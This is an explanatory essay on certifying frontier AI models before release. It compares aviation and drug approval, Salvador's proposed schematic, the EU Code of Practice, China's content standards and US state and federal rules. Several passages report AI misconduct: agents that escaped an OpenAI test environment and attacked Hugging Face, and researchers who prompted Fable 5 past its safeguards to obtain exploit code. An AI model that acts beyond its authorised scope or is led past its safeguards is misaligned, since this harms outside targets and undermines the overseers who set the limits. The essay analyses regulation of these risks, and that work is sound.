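# Certifying frontier AI models before release: readiness conditions, compliance arguments and how they are checked

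## What certification before release means and where the idea comes from

Certification before release is a form of regulation that makes it illegal for a developer to deploy a frontier AI model until a certifier has found that the model meets stated conditions. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Deployment means making the model available to the public, to selected customers or to the developer's own staff, and a certificate can allow one of these and not another. The certifier may be a public agency or a private body acting under public authority. The developer submits a trained model and a release plan. The certifier can then approve the release, reject it, or approve it within limits, which might cover who gets access, for what purposes, and which safeguards must be running.

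Under what Salvador (2024) calls approval regulation, a firm may not market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments on the product itself. Governments already regulate airliners and medicines this way, and Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes doing the same with AI.

Certification differs from four similar arrangements. Under a notification rule, a developer tells the government that it is training or about to release a model, and the release goes ahead. Voluntary testing gives an outside team access to the model, but the developer chooses which tests to allow and may release the model whatever the results. An audit of procedures establishes whether a company follows its own safety policy. It makes no finding about the model, so a company could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Liability applies after the harm,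 when a court makes the developer pay. Salvador treats the prospect of paying as a cost that a firm weighs when it decides how much risk to accept, which is reasonable for harms that the firm could afford to pay for, but much less so for harms that it could not.

Salvador argues that a regulator with the power to recall a product controls its release in practice, and so is effectively an approval regulator. That seems right for a model that runs only on its developer's own computers. The argument fails once somebody has published or stolen the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights are effectively a single computer file, and no regulator can recall it. This is a large part of the case for deciding before release.

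### Condition, data, argument, finding

A certifier's approval depends on four linked elements. The first is a readiness condition, something that must be true of a model and its safeguards before deployment. The full list of conditions agreed for one model is its certification basis, and the certifier makes the final decision on what it includes.

The scope condition, for example, is that "the model stays within the scope its operator has authorised." An operator might let a model edit one code repository and forbid it to touch anything else. To show that the model would comply, the developer writes and carries out a certification plan that lists tests, procedures and dates. The results, called compliance data, might include records of test runs in which the model had both the means and some reason to act outside the repository.

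Clean records cover only the runs that the developer tried, so the developer also has to supply a compliance argument, the reasoning that leads from the data to the claim that the condition is met. The developer would have to explain why the test tasks resemble real ones, why good behaviour in tests should carry over to ordinary use, and what would catch the model if it misbehaved. Companies in several hazardous industries put such reasoning into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The security argument is the part of the compliance argument that deals with theft of the model, tampering and unauthorised access.

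The certifier examines the data and the reasoning and decides whether the condition is met. An assessor, an independent party that tests the model or reviews the argument, can help but does not decide. The developer bears the burden of proof throughout, so the certifier can reject a weak argument without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

### How an aircraft design gets its certificate

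Much of this vocabulary comes from aircraft type certification, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new designs. FAA staff work from an internal order, *Type Certification* (2023), which divides a project into conceptual design, requirements definition, compliance planning, implementation and post-certification activities. A type certificate approves the design and its operating limitations, but the manufacturer needs separate approval to produce the aircraft.

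Before applying, the manufacturer briefs the FAA on its planned design, especially anything unusual in it. The application must include a certification plan, even if the plan is incomplete. If the plan makes the FAA doubt that the applicant understands the size of the project, the FAA should reject the application. For larger projects, the FAA also sets up a type certification board, a team of FAA managers that meets the applicant as the project moves from phase to phase and resolves whatever is blocking the next phase.

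Next, the FAA establishes the certification basis, and the applicant agrees to it. The basis lists the parts of the federal airworthiness code that the design must satisfy and which version applies, which normally depends on the date of application. After that, the FAA may not impose new policy on the project, except to deal with an unsafe feature that it has already made other manufacturers correct, so the manufacturer knows what it has to meet. An AI certifier would find it harder to keep its requirements fixed, because its view of what is dangerous could change between application and release.

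When an aircraft design has a novel or unusual feature that the code's existing standards don't adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it, usually after public comment. Salvador counts 32 of them for the Airbus A380. The FAA is not allowed to use special conditions to tighten the standards for ordinary designs. The code has no separate standards for airships, gliders and some other aircraft, so the FAA develops criteria for them that are equivalent to the published standards. A frontier model would be in roughly the same position as an airship, except that there would be no published standards on which to base equivalent criteria.

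The certification plan then has to match the basis. The applicant describes how it will show compliance with the requirements that apply, whether by ground test, flight test, analysis, similarity or another accepted means. The applicant also lists the articles it will test, the documents it will submit and the milestones it expects to reach, and it must complete the plan before the implementation phase begins. In the FAA's template, *Project Specific Certification Plan*, the applicant signs and the FAA concurs. Neither side may promise a fixed certification date in the plan, because that would change what it takes to earn the certificate.

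An earlier copy of the order, the FAA's *Order 8110.4C* (2022), divides the implementation phase into generating compliance data, substantiating compliance and finding compliance. Inspectors first check that the test article conforms to the design, because testing an article that differs from the design would not show that the design complies. The FAA approves the applicant's test plans and witnesses tests. To show compliance, the applicant runs its own flight tests and writes reports that connect the results to the requirements. The FAA reviews the reports and authorises official flight tests with its own pilots in the cockpit. If it is satisfied, it makes a finding of compliance. The board holds a final meeting, and the FAA issues the certificate with a data sheet. Work on continued airworthiness continues for as long as the type is in service.

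In practice, the FAA does not make every finding of compliance itself. Under the order, many of its duties can be performed by designees, people from outside the agency whom it appoints to act as engineers, inspectors or test pilots on its behalf, and who may work for the applicant. The product certification guide that the FAA shares with industry goes further and sets out a gradual reduction in the FAA's direct involvement in applicants' compliance work. An applicant's employees can therefore work on both showing and finding compliance, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

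Drug approval differs from aircraft certification because engineers can calculate much of how a wing will behave before anyone flies it, whereas a drug's effects in people appear only when people take it. A trained model is closer to the drug, because nobody can work out its behaviour from its design. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing it only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and amendments in 1962 added clinical trials of safety and effectiveness. According to Salvador, companies now take a drug through successive phases of trials overseen by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers then have six to ten months to decide whether to approve it.

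### The first calls to license frontier AI

Several proposals to apply this kind of approval to AI appeared in 2023. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, both told the US Senate that they favoured licensing, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in a framework for legislation. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, were more cautious. They called for processes to set safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were doing, and a way to secure compliance. Their options for securing compliance included licensing deployment, and potentially development, and giving a supervisory authority the power to punish breaches. They thought voluntary certification was unlikely to be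 enough by itself, but they also warned about overregulation and conceded that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulator to use. In *Safe Before Sale*, published the same year by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop drew lessons for AI from the FDA. Salvador rates it the most thorough earlier treatment, though it lacks a detailed model of the process.

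The reasons Anderljung and colleagues gave for regulating frontier AI support certification before release but also suggest its limits. Developers find it hard to prevent misuse of a model after release, and models can spread quickly, so it makes sense to decide beforehand whether to release one. But they also argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, which means a certifier may find that every condition is met and still miss a dangerous capability. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments after deployment whenever significant new information came in.

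### Salvador's schematic

Salvador based the schematic mainly on aviation because a new airliner and a new frontier model go through much the same stages: design, a long and expensive build, testing, release, and monitoring in service. The schematic is a proposal that no state has adopted. In it, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, placed in the US Department of Energy to make the example concrete, certifies models. A model's life is divided into five phases, and each of the first four ends at a gate that the developer may not pass without the regulator's approval.

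| Phase | What the developer does | What the regulator does | What it takes to pass the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Plans the next model and consults informally | Advises on which designs could later prove demonstrably safe | A report of the computing power planned for training |
| Before training | Applies for permission to train | Checks capability forecasts, safety measures and the security of sites | A training authorisation |
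| Training | Trains the model, tests it at intervals and drafts the certification plan | Monitors the run and drafts the certification basis | A verified basis, plan and final model |
| Compliance showing and finding | Runs the planned tests and argues from the results | Repeats a sample of the tests, tries its own and checks the arguments | Approval to deploy, with conditions |
| Post-deployment | Tests the model again and reports incidents | Inspects, and may fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate | No gate |

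At the end of the ideation phase, the developer reports how much computing power it plans to use to train the model. Only models that will take more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) go through the rest of the process. Salvador took this threshold from the US executive order on AI then in force, and would let the regulator also include models just below it or smaller models with novel designs.

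The authorisation before training has no close equivalent in type certification. A half-built airliner endangers few people, but a trained model is worth stealing as soon as it exists, and its developer can secretly use it internally. To get authorisation, a developer submits details of the model, a training timeline, its safety measures, its arrangements for secure sites, and forecasts of the model's scores at various checkpoints (intermediate versions saved during training), each with a tolerance range. If the scores fall outside that range, the developer must revise its later forecasts, and if the new ones point to a much more capable model, it must strengthen security to match. In an extreme case, the regulator may halt the run. Salvador's example is a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training.

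This gives the developer a reason to forecast honestly, since it pays for unnecessary precautions if the forecast is too high and risks a pause if the forecast is too low. However, the forecasts extrapolate from known relationships between computing power and performance, and Salvador concedes that the method may not reveal capabilities that emerge abruptly.

Salvador also departs from aviation in the timing of compliance planning. The FAA settles the basis and the plan before formal compliance testing begins. Salvador would have both written during the months it takes to train a model, partly to save time and partly so that the regulator can add special conditions when a checkpoint shows something unexpected. If a model turned out to be able to navigate the internet unaided, for instance, the regulator could require it to respect websites' instructions to automated visitors. This timing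 would make it easier to fit the conditions to the model, because the regulator and developer would be negotiating them as the results came in, with a large investment already sunk in the model.

Deployment approval consists of two documents. A deployment card states the conditions under which the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. Instructions for continued safety set out the testing, reporting and inspection that continue afterwards. The certificate needs no regular renewal. A developer whose model fails a condition can bring more evidence, change the model and repeat a large sample of the tests, or ask for a narrower deployment to which the condition does not apply. Salvador expects many developers to prefer the narrower deployment.

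Salvador argued that aviation was worth copying because US commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, at more than ten million flights a year. That record is now out of date. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Washington. The collision killed 67 people, 64 on the airliner and three on the helicopter, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The NTSB attributed it in part to systemic failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. Type certification deals mainly with the design of the aircraft, so the accident is weak evidence against it. The earlier safety record was also weaker evidence for it than Salvador supposed, because controllers, pilots and mechanics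 contributed to that record too. The NTSB found that safety data had shown repeated close encounters near the airport and that the FAA did not act on them in time. This finding is relevant to the last phase of the schematic, which relies on incident reports.

The computing threshold is also out of date. In 2024 it excluded every existing model, but frontier models have since passed it. This was predictable from the growth in training computation, which Salvador cites as more than fourfold a year. At that rate, training runs go from a tenth of the threshold to the full threshold in under two years. A fixed threshold also measures capability less well as methods improve. A model of late 2023 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) outscored the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion, on a standard knowledge test. The regulator would have to keep raising the threshold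 or accept a growing number of applications, and a small, efficient model could still fall below it.

The largest gap is in the certification basis. Salvador asks that its requirements be demonstrable, specific and comprehensive, but admits that these aims conflict, since a list of very specific tests can leave out something important and still look reassuring. The FAA starts each project from a code it has built up over decades, but Salvador has no such code and does not try to write one, saying that a sufficient list of requirements would probably be longer than the whole proposal.

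## What existing laws require a developer to show before release

By December 2026 the European Union, China and several American states had rules about what a developer must do before or when it releases a powerful AI model. One can judge how close each comes to certification by what the developer must show, in what form and to whom, and by whether anyone can stop the release. China's filing system comes closest to requiring approval before release, but its tests mostly concern what a chatbot may say. The European and American rules deal with catastrophic risk, but they let the developer decide whether to release the model.

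### The European Union: the developer judges its own model

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it is specific to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones and its harm could spread at scale. A company that puts such a model on the EU market has to assess and reduce the risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

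The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides more. The chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

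A signatory first writes a framework, a standing document on how it manages risk across its models, and must settle it at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can therefore read the company's general method before a launch, but not yet its case for the particular model.

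For every model, the developer must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It writes scenarios for each risk, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

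Next, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself. For each of the four risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The developer must also justify why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It must include a safety margin, because the tests may have understated the model's abilities, the model may improve later, and someone may bypass the safeguards.

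The Code sets no common level of acceptable risk for developers to meet. One developer could set its tier for cyberattacks at finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in widely used software without human help, and another could set it at taking over a well-defended company network. Both tiers are measurable, and both developers could find their models acceptable while accepting quite different amounts of risk. The Code's usual word for how much is enough is "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary to achieve the purpose of the assessment or mitigation. This definition doesn't help much if the two developers disagree about what is necessary.

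The security requirements are more exact. Signatories have to protect the model against insiders and against outside attackers who don't work for a state. The Code describes these outsiders as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million, and good attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company. An assessor could design a test around that description much more easily than around "acceptable" loss of control.

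Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks. This resembles a readiness condition, except that the developer writes the condition and decides whether the model meets it. Developers must also state in their framework whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, but they may answer that none do.

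### The Model Report and the outside evaluator

The developer makes its case for a particular model in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office. This report is the nearest European equivalent to a compliance argument. It contains a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the developer reached its decision. Listing those conditions in advance gives a reviewer specific things to watch for after release. If one of them occurs, the developer has to update the report.

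The report also includes test results, how the testers ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The developer must compare the risk with safeguards in place against the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities, which lets a reader see how much the safeguards reduce the risk.

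The developer must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, possibly on the same day. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report may follow up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer sends an interim version with its justification without delay. Customers could be using a model for three weeks before the Office sees the detailed test results. If the developer later changes the model significantly, it must finish a new assessment before the change reaches the market, but it has five business days to show the Office the updated report.

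The report is required only for models released on the market, not for those used only by the developer's own staff. But the promise to proceed only with acceptable risks also covers internal use.

Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. They must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and they need expertise in the particular risk. The developer has to give them adequate access, which can include a version of the model with few safeguards. It also has to give them enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

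A developer may skip outside testing if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model whose risks give no cause for concern. The developer must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and creates no materially different risk scenario. It may also skip outside testing if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty. This second exception is reasonable while few organisations can do the testing, but it means a shortage of evaluators does not delay a release.

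A developer can still release a model if evaluators find something alarming, but it must state in the Model Report whether and how their findings informed its decision.

A developer can start selling a model while the AI Office is still reading its Model Report, whereas an aircraft has to wait for its certificate. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to reply, and its silence doesn't mean it has found the model safe.

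### What the Commission can do since 2 August 2026

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until a year later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, did not postpone these duties for developers of frontier models. It did postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028.

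The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also run its own evaluation of a model and restrict that model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

A procedural regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how developers give the Commission technical access, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a developer can respond to preliminary findings before a fine. The law firm CMS noted that the draft would let the Commission require access to source code, weights and the infrastructure on which a model runs. That would be enough for a serious examination. But the regulation doesn't set a common level of acceptable risk, which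 the Code also lacks.

On 11 September 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with actual incidents. So the Commission can stop a release in the EU, but only if it decides to act, and a recall would come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

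Regnier was responding to incidents during testing. In July 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were supposed to attack only targets inside the test. This is a failure of the scope condition. It is doubtful whether the AI Act covers it, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions.

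Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that specialists thought the EU AI Act did not apply, while a Commission representative thought it could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market. If the specialists are right, the Commission has little power over a dangerous model before release, the period that certification is meant to cover.

So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe.

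Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon about those questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the companies did report incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Code requires a developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, so the requirement is of little use if the developer hasn't noticed. Virkkunen said that investigations could follow.

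### China: numeric pass marks for content

China regulates AI services rather than models. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Under these measures, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's safety and file the results with the authorities. Because the requirement covers only public services, a frontier model that its developer uses only in-house needs no filing. A modest chatbot can need one, since the requirement doesn't depend on how much computing power was used in training.

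TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the technical requirements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. The national standard that followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It adds much more detail on how to check each requirement but keeps the same main pass marks.

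Under the 2024 document, the company records whether it meets each requirement, does not meet it, or finds it inapplicable, and must support each answer. If it uses a different measure from the one prescribed, it can explain why and offer proof that the measure is equally effective. The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report. The report closely resembles the compliance paperwork for an aircraft, which also allows alternative means of compliance.

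The pass marks are more precise than anything in the European Code:

| What the company tests | Questions it must have ready | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers what it should answer | 500 | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
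| Whether training data is clean, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% of items |
| Whether training data is clean, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% of items |

The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing with a model that declines to discuss anything sensitive. The questions a model should answer therefore include ones on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as on gender, age and health. A company must also update its question banks at least once a month, which makes it harder to train a model on a fixed set of questions.

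The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medical information. A few risks overlap with public safety, but the list is essentially about content.

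The standard sets an exact pass mark and the number of questions needed on each subject, but the company writes the questions itself and can choose how hard to make them. Two companies could both score 95% on refusals even if one asked blunt questions and the other used the tricks that determined users try.

Whether a model passes also depends partly on luck in the sampling. A model that would answer 7% of the questions it ought to refuse would answer an average of 21 in a random sample of 300, which is too many to pass. But about one time in ten it would answer 15 or fewer and pass, because the standard has no safety margin for sampling error.

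More importantly, the pass marks suit harms that are small individually. If 10% of sampled answers contain a slur or a false claim, the company can correct the model and the damage is limited. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for instructions that help someone make a biological weapon. A certifier would want evidence that such failures were extremely rare, and a sample of 1,000 ordinary questions can't provide it.

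The 2024 document did tell companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for any of these dangers, and the 2025 standard has no corresponding passage. Neither document tests for the scope condition, so a model could get full marks and still fail that condition.

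The Chinese filing appears to work as a permit, which would let the authorities stop a release. TC260 told companies that build on another firm's model to use only one that had been filed, which would make little sense if filing were only a notification. But neither standard specifies what happens when a report concludes that a service only partly meets the requirements, which leaves open how much discretion the authorities have. The American translators of the 2025 standard also thought it unclear how far the authorities could enforce the stricter parts, given how hard Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release new versions.

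### California, New York and Illinois: publishing the developer's reasons

The US federal government reviews some models before release but does not publish the conditions they must meet. States have taken a different approach, starting with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) of 2025.

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Salvador's schematic. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its assessment of that model. The state can penalise a developer that breaks the promises in its own framework, but it has little to enforce if the developer made few promises. No Californian authority approves the framework or the model.

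Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, warns that lawmakers may fix bad rules in place if they act too early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 addresses this problem by relying on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and by giving public bodies a role in verifying their claims.

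This is a sensible position for a state that doesn't yet know what to require. But after a year, Singer and colleagues still consider basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how the state should sort the incident information it receives. They regard the law as a first step and think California needs more capacity to evaluate models.

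AB 1405, a separate California measure, concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry could make qualified assessors easier to find, but it wouldn't by itself require anyone to test a model before release or give the auditor a say in whether it is released. Another proposal, SB 813, would give private bodies a larger role.

New York came closer to forbidding dangerous releases. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the signed version required developers to adopt safeguards against the "unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. In the article, Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, called this "fundamentally different" from having to describe the risks.

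When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she and the legislature had already agreed to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Lawmakers replaced much of the text with language from California's law but kept several of their own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

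New York's amended RAISE Act appears to have dropped the ban on deployment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a large developer's published framework must instead cover how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The same duty applies to decisions about using a model extensively in-house, which is an advantage over the European Model Report. Large developers are those with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Every frontier model developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or at deployment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

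The change removed a readiness condition from New York's law, though a certifier could not easily have used it. Nobody had defined how much risk was unreasonable for a frontier model, and no public body would have decided the question before release. The developer would have made its own judgement, and a court could have disagreed later, perhaps after the harm. Even so, the original rule would have let the state argue that a release was illegal because the safeguards were inadequate. Under the amended Act, the state would have to argue that the developer failed to publish what it should have or did not tell the truth.

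Illinois's SB 315 follows the approach of California's SB 53. Singer and colleagues count it, along with New York's law, among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

### The regimes compared

The Chinese standard has the most precise conditions because it measures things a company can count quickly, such as refusals. The European Code covers much more serious risks, but it specifies only how a developer should reason about them, not how much risk is too much. No legislature has written the conditions that a certifier for frontier models would need, which would be about as broad as the European Code's and much closer to the Chinese standard's in precision.

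| Regime | What the developer must show | In what form | To whom | Can anyone stop the release? | How precise are the conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | That systemic risks are acceptable by the developer's own criteria | Framework and Model Report, usually with outside testing | The AI Office, by the time of release or up to 15 business days later | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the developer needs no approval | Precise on procedure and parts of security; no common level of acceptable risk |
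| China: filing and GB/T 45654-2025 | That a public service meets requirements on data, content and safeguards | Assessment report with a result for each requirement | The authorities that handle filings | Apparently yes, since the filing seems to work as a permit | Numeric pass marks for content; none for catastrophic risk |
| California: SB 53 (Illinois's SB 315 is similar) | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk | Published framework and transparency report | The public and the state | No approval needed; the state can penalise breaches | Precise on who is covered; the developer sets its own risk thresholds |
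| New York: RAISE Act as amended, from January 2027 | How it assesses risk and reviews safeguards when deciding to deploy | Published framework and transparency report | The public and the state | No approval needed; the earlier ban appears to have gone | Precise on who is covered; the developer sets its own risk thresholds |

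## The United States in 2026: government review without published conditions

In June 2026 the US federal government twice restricted access to a new frontier model without publishing what the developer would have to show to get the restriction lifted. In one case it used export-control powers written for other purposes, and in the other it made only a request to the developer. Agencies were still designing the review that President Trump had ordered at the start of the month.

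### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), the administration changed its mind about government involvement because new models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. The order's review therefore covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons or loss of control, and it contains nothing like the scope condition.

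The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop a classified way to measure a model's cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models have reached that threshold. The departments also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the order doesn't define trusted partners, and that developers will probably have to ask the government whether their models are covered, because the measurements are classified.

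Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Many press reports described this period as coming before public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days instead of 30, according to Tom's Hardware. The order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with the trusted partners before public release.

The order also makes testing formally voluntary and gives nobody the job of approving or rejecting a release. The classified threshold determines which models are covered, but the order doesn't state what conditions a covered model must meet.

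Participation is voluntary under the order, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. However, the order leaves in place any powers that agencies already have under other laws. The lawyers writing in Mondaq thought participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that stayed out could face national security scrutiny.

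Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, more or less confirmed this in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway. The bureau had already used one of these tools by then.

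### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". News Times (2026) reprinted Bloomberg's report of the wording. The restriction applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

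The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to confidentially tell one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one so broadly.

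The letter may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, whereas the letter covered all foreigners. Export rules also apply to a "release" of technology, which has usually meant handing over something like source code. A Fable user gets answers to questions but never sees the weights. The government could reply that people can use a model's answers to train a rival model, but under the department's rules, potential access to a technology is not a release. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June.

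The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, and it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

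Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but an outsider could repeat the comparison with other models.

The government gave a different account. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration claimed that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, was responsible for this work. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the department was worried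 about something other than the strength of the safeguards, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the evaluation.

The US government had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. By Anthropic's count, the government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours testing them. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But no published rule established whether a narrower bypass would be acceptable, so the testing couldn't settle whether the model was ready. When somebody found a narrow bypass, the government was free to treat it as disqualifying three days after the release.

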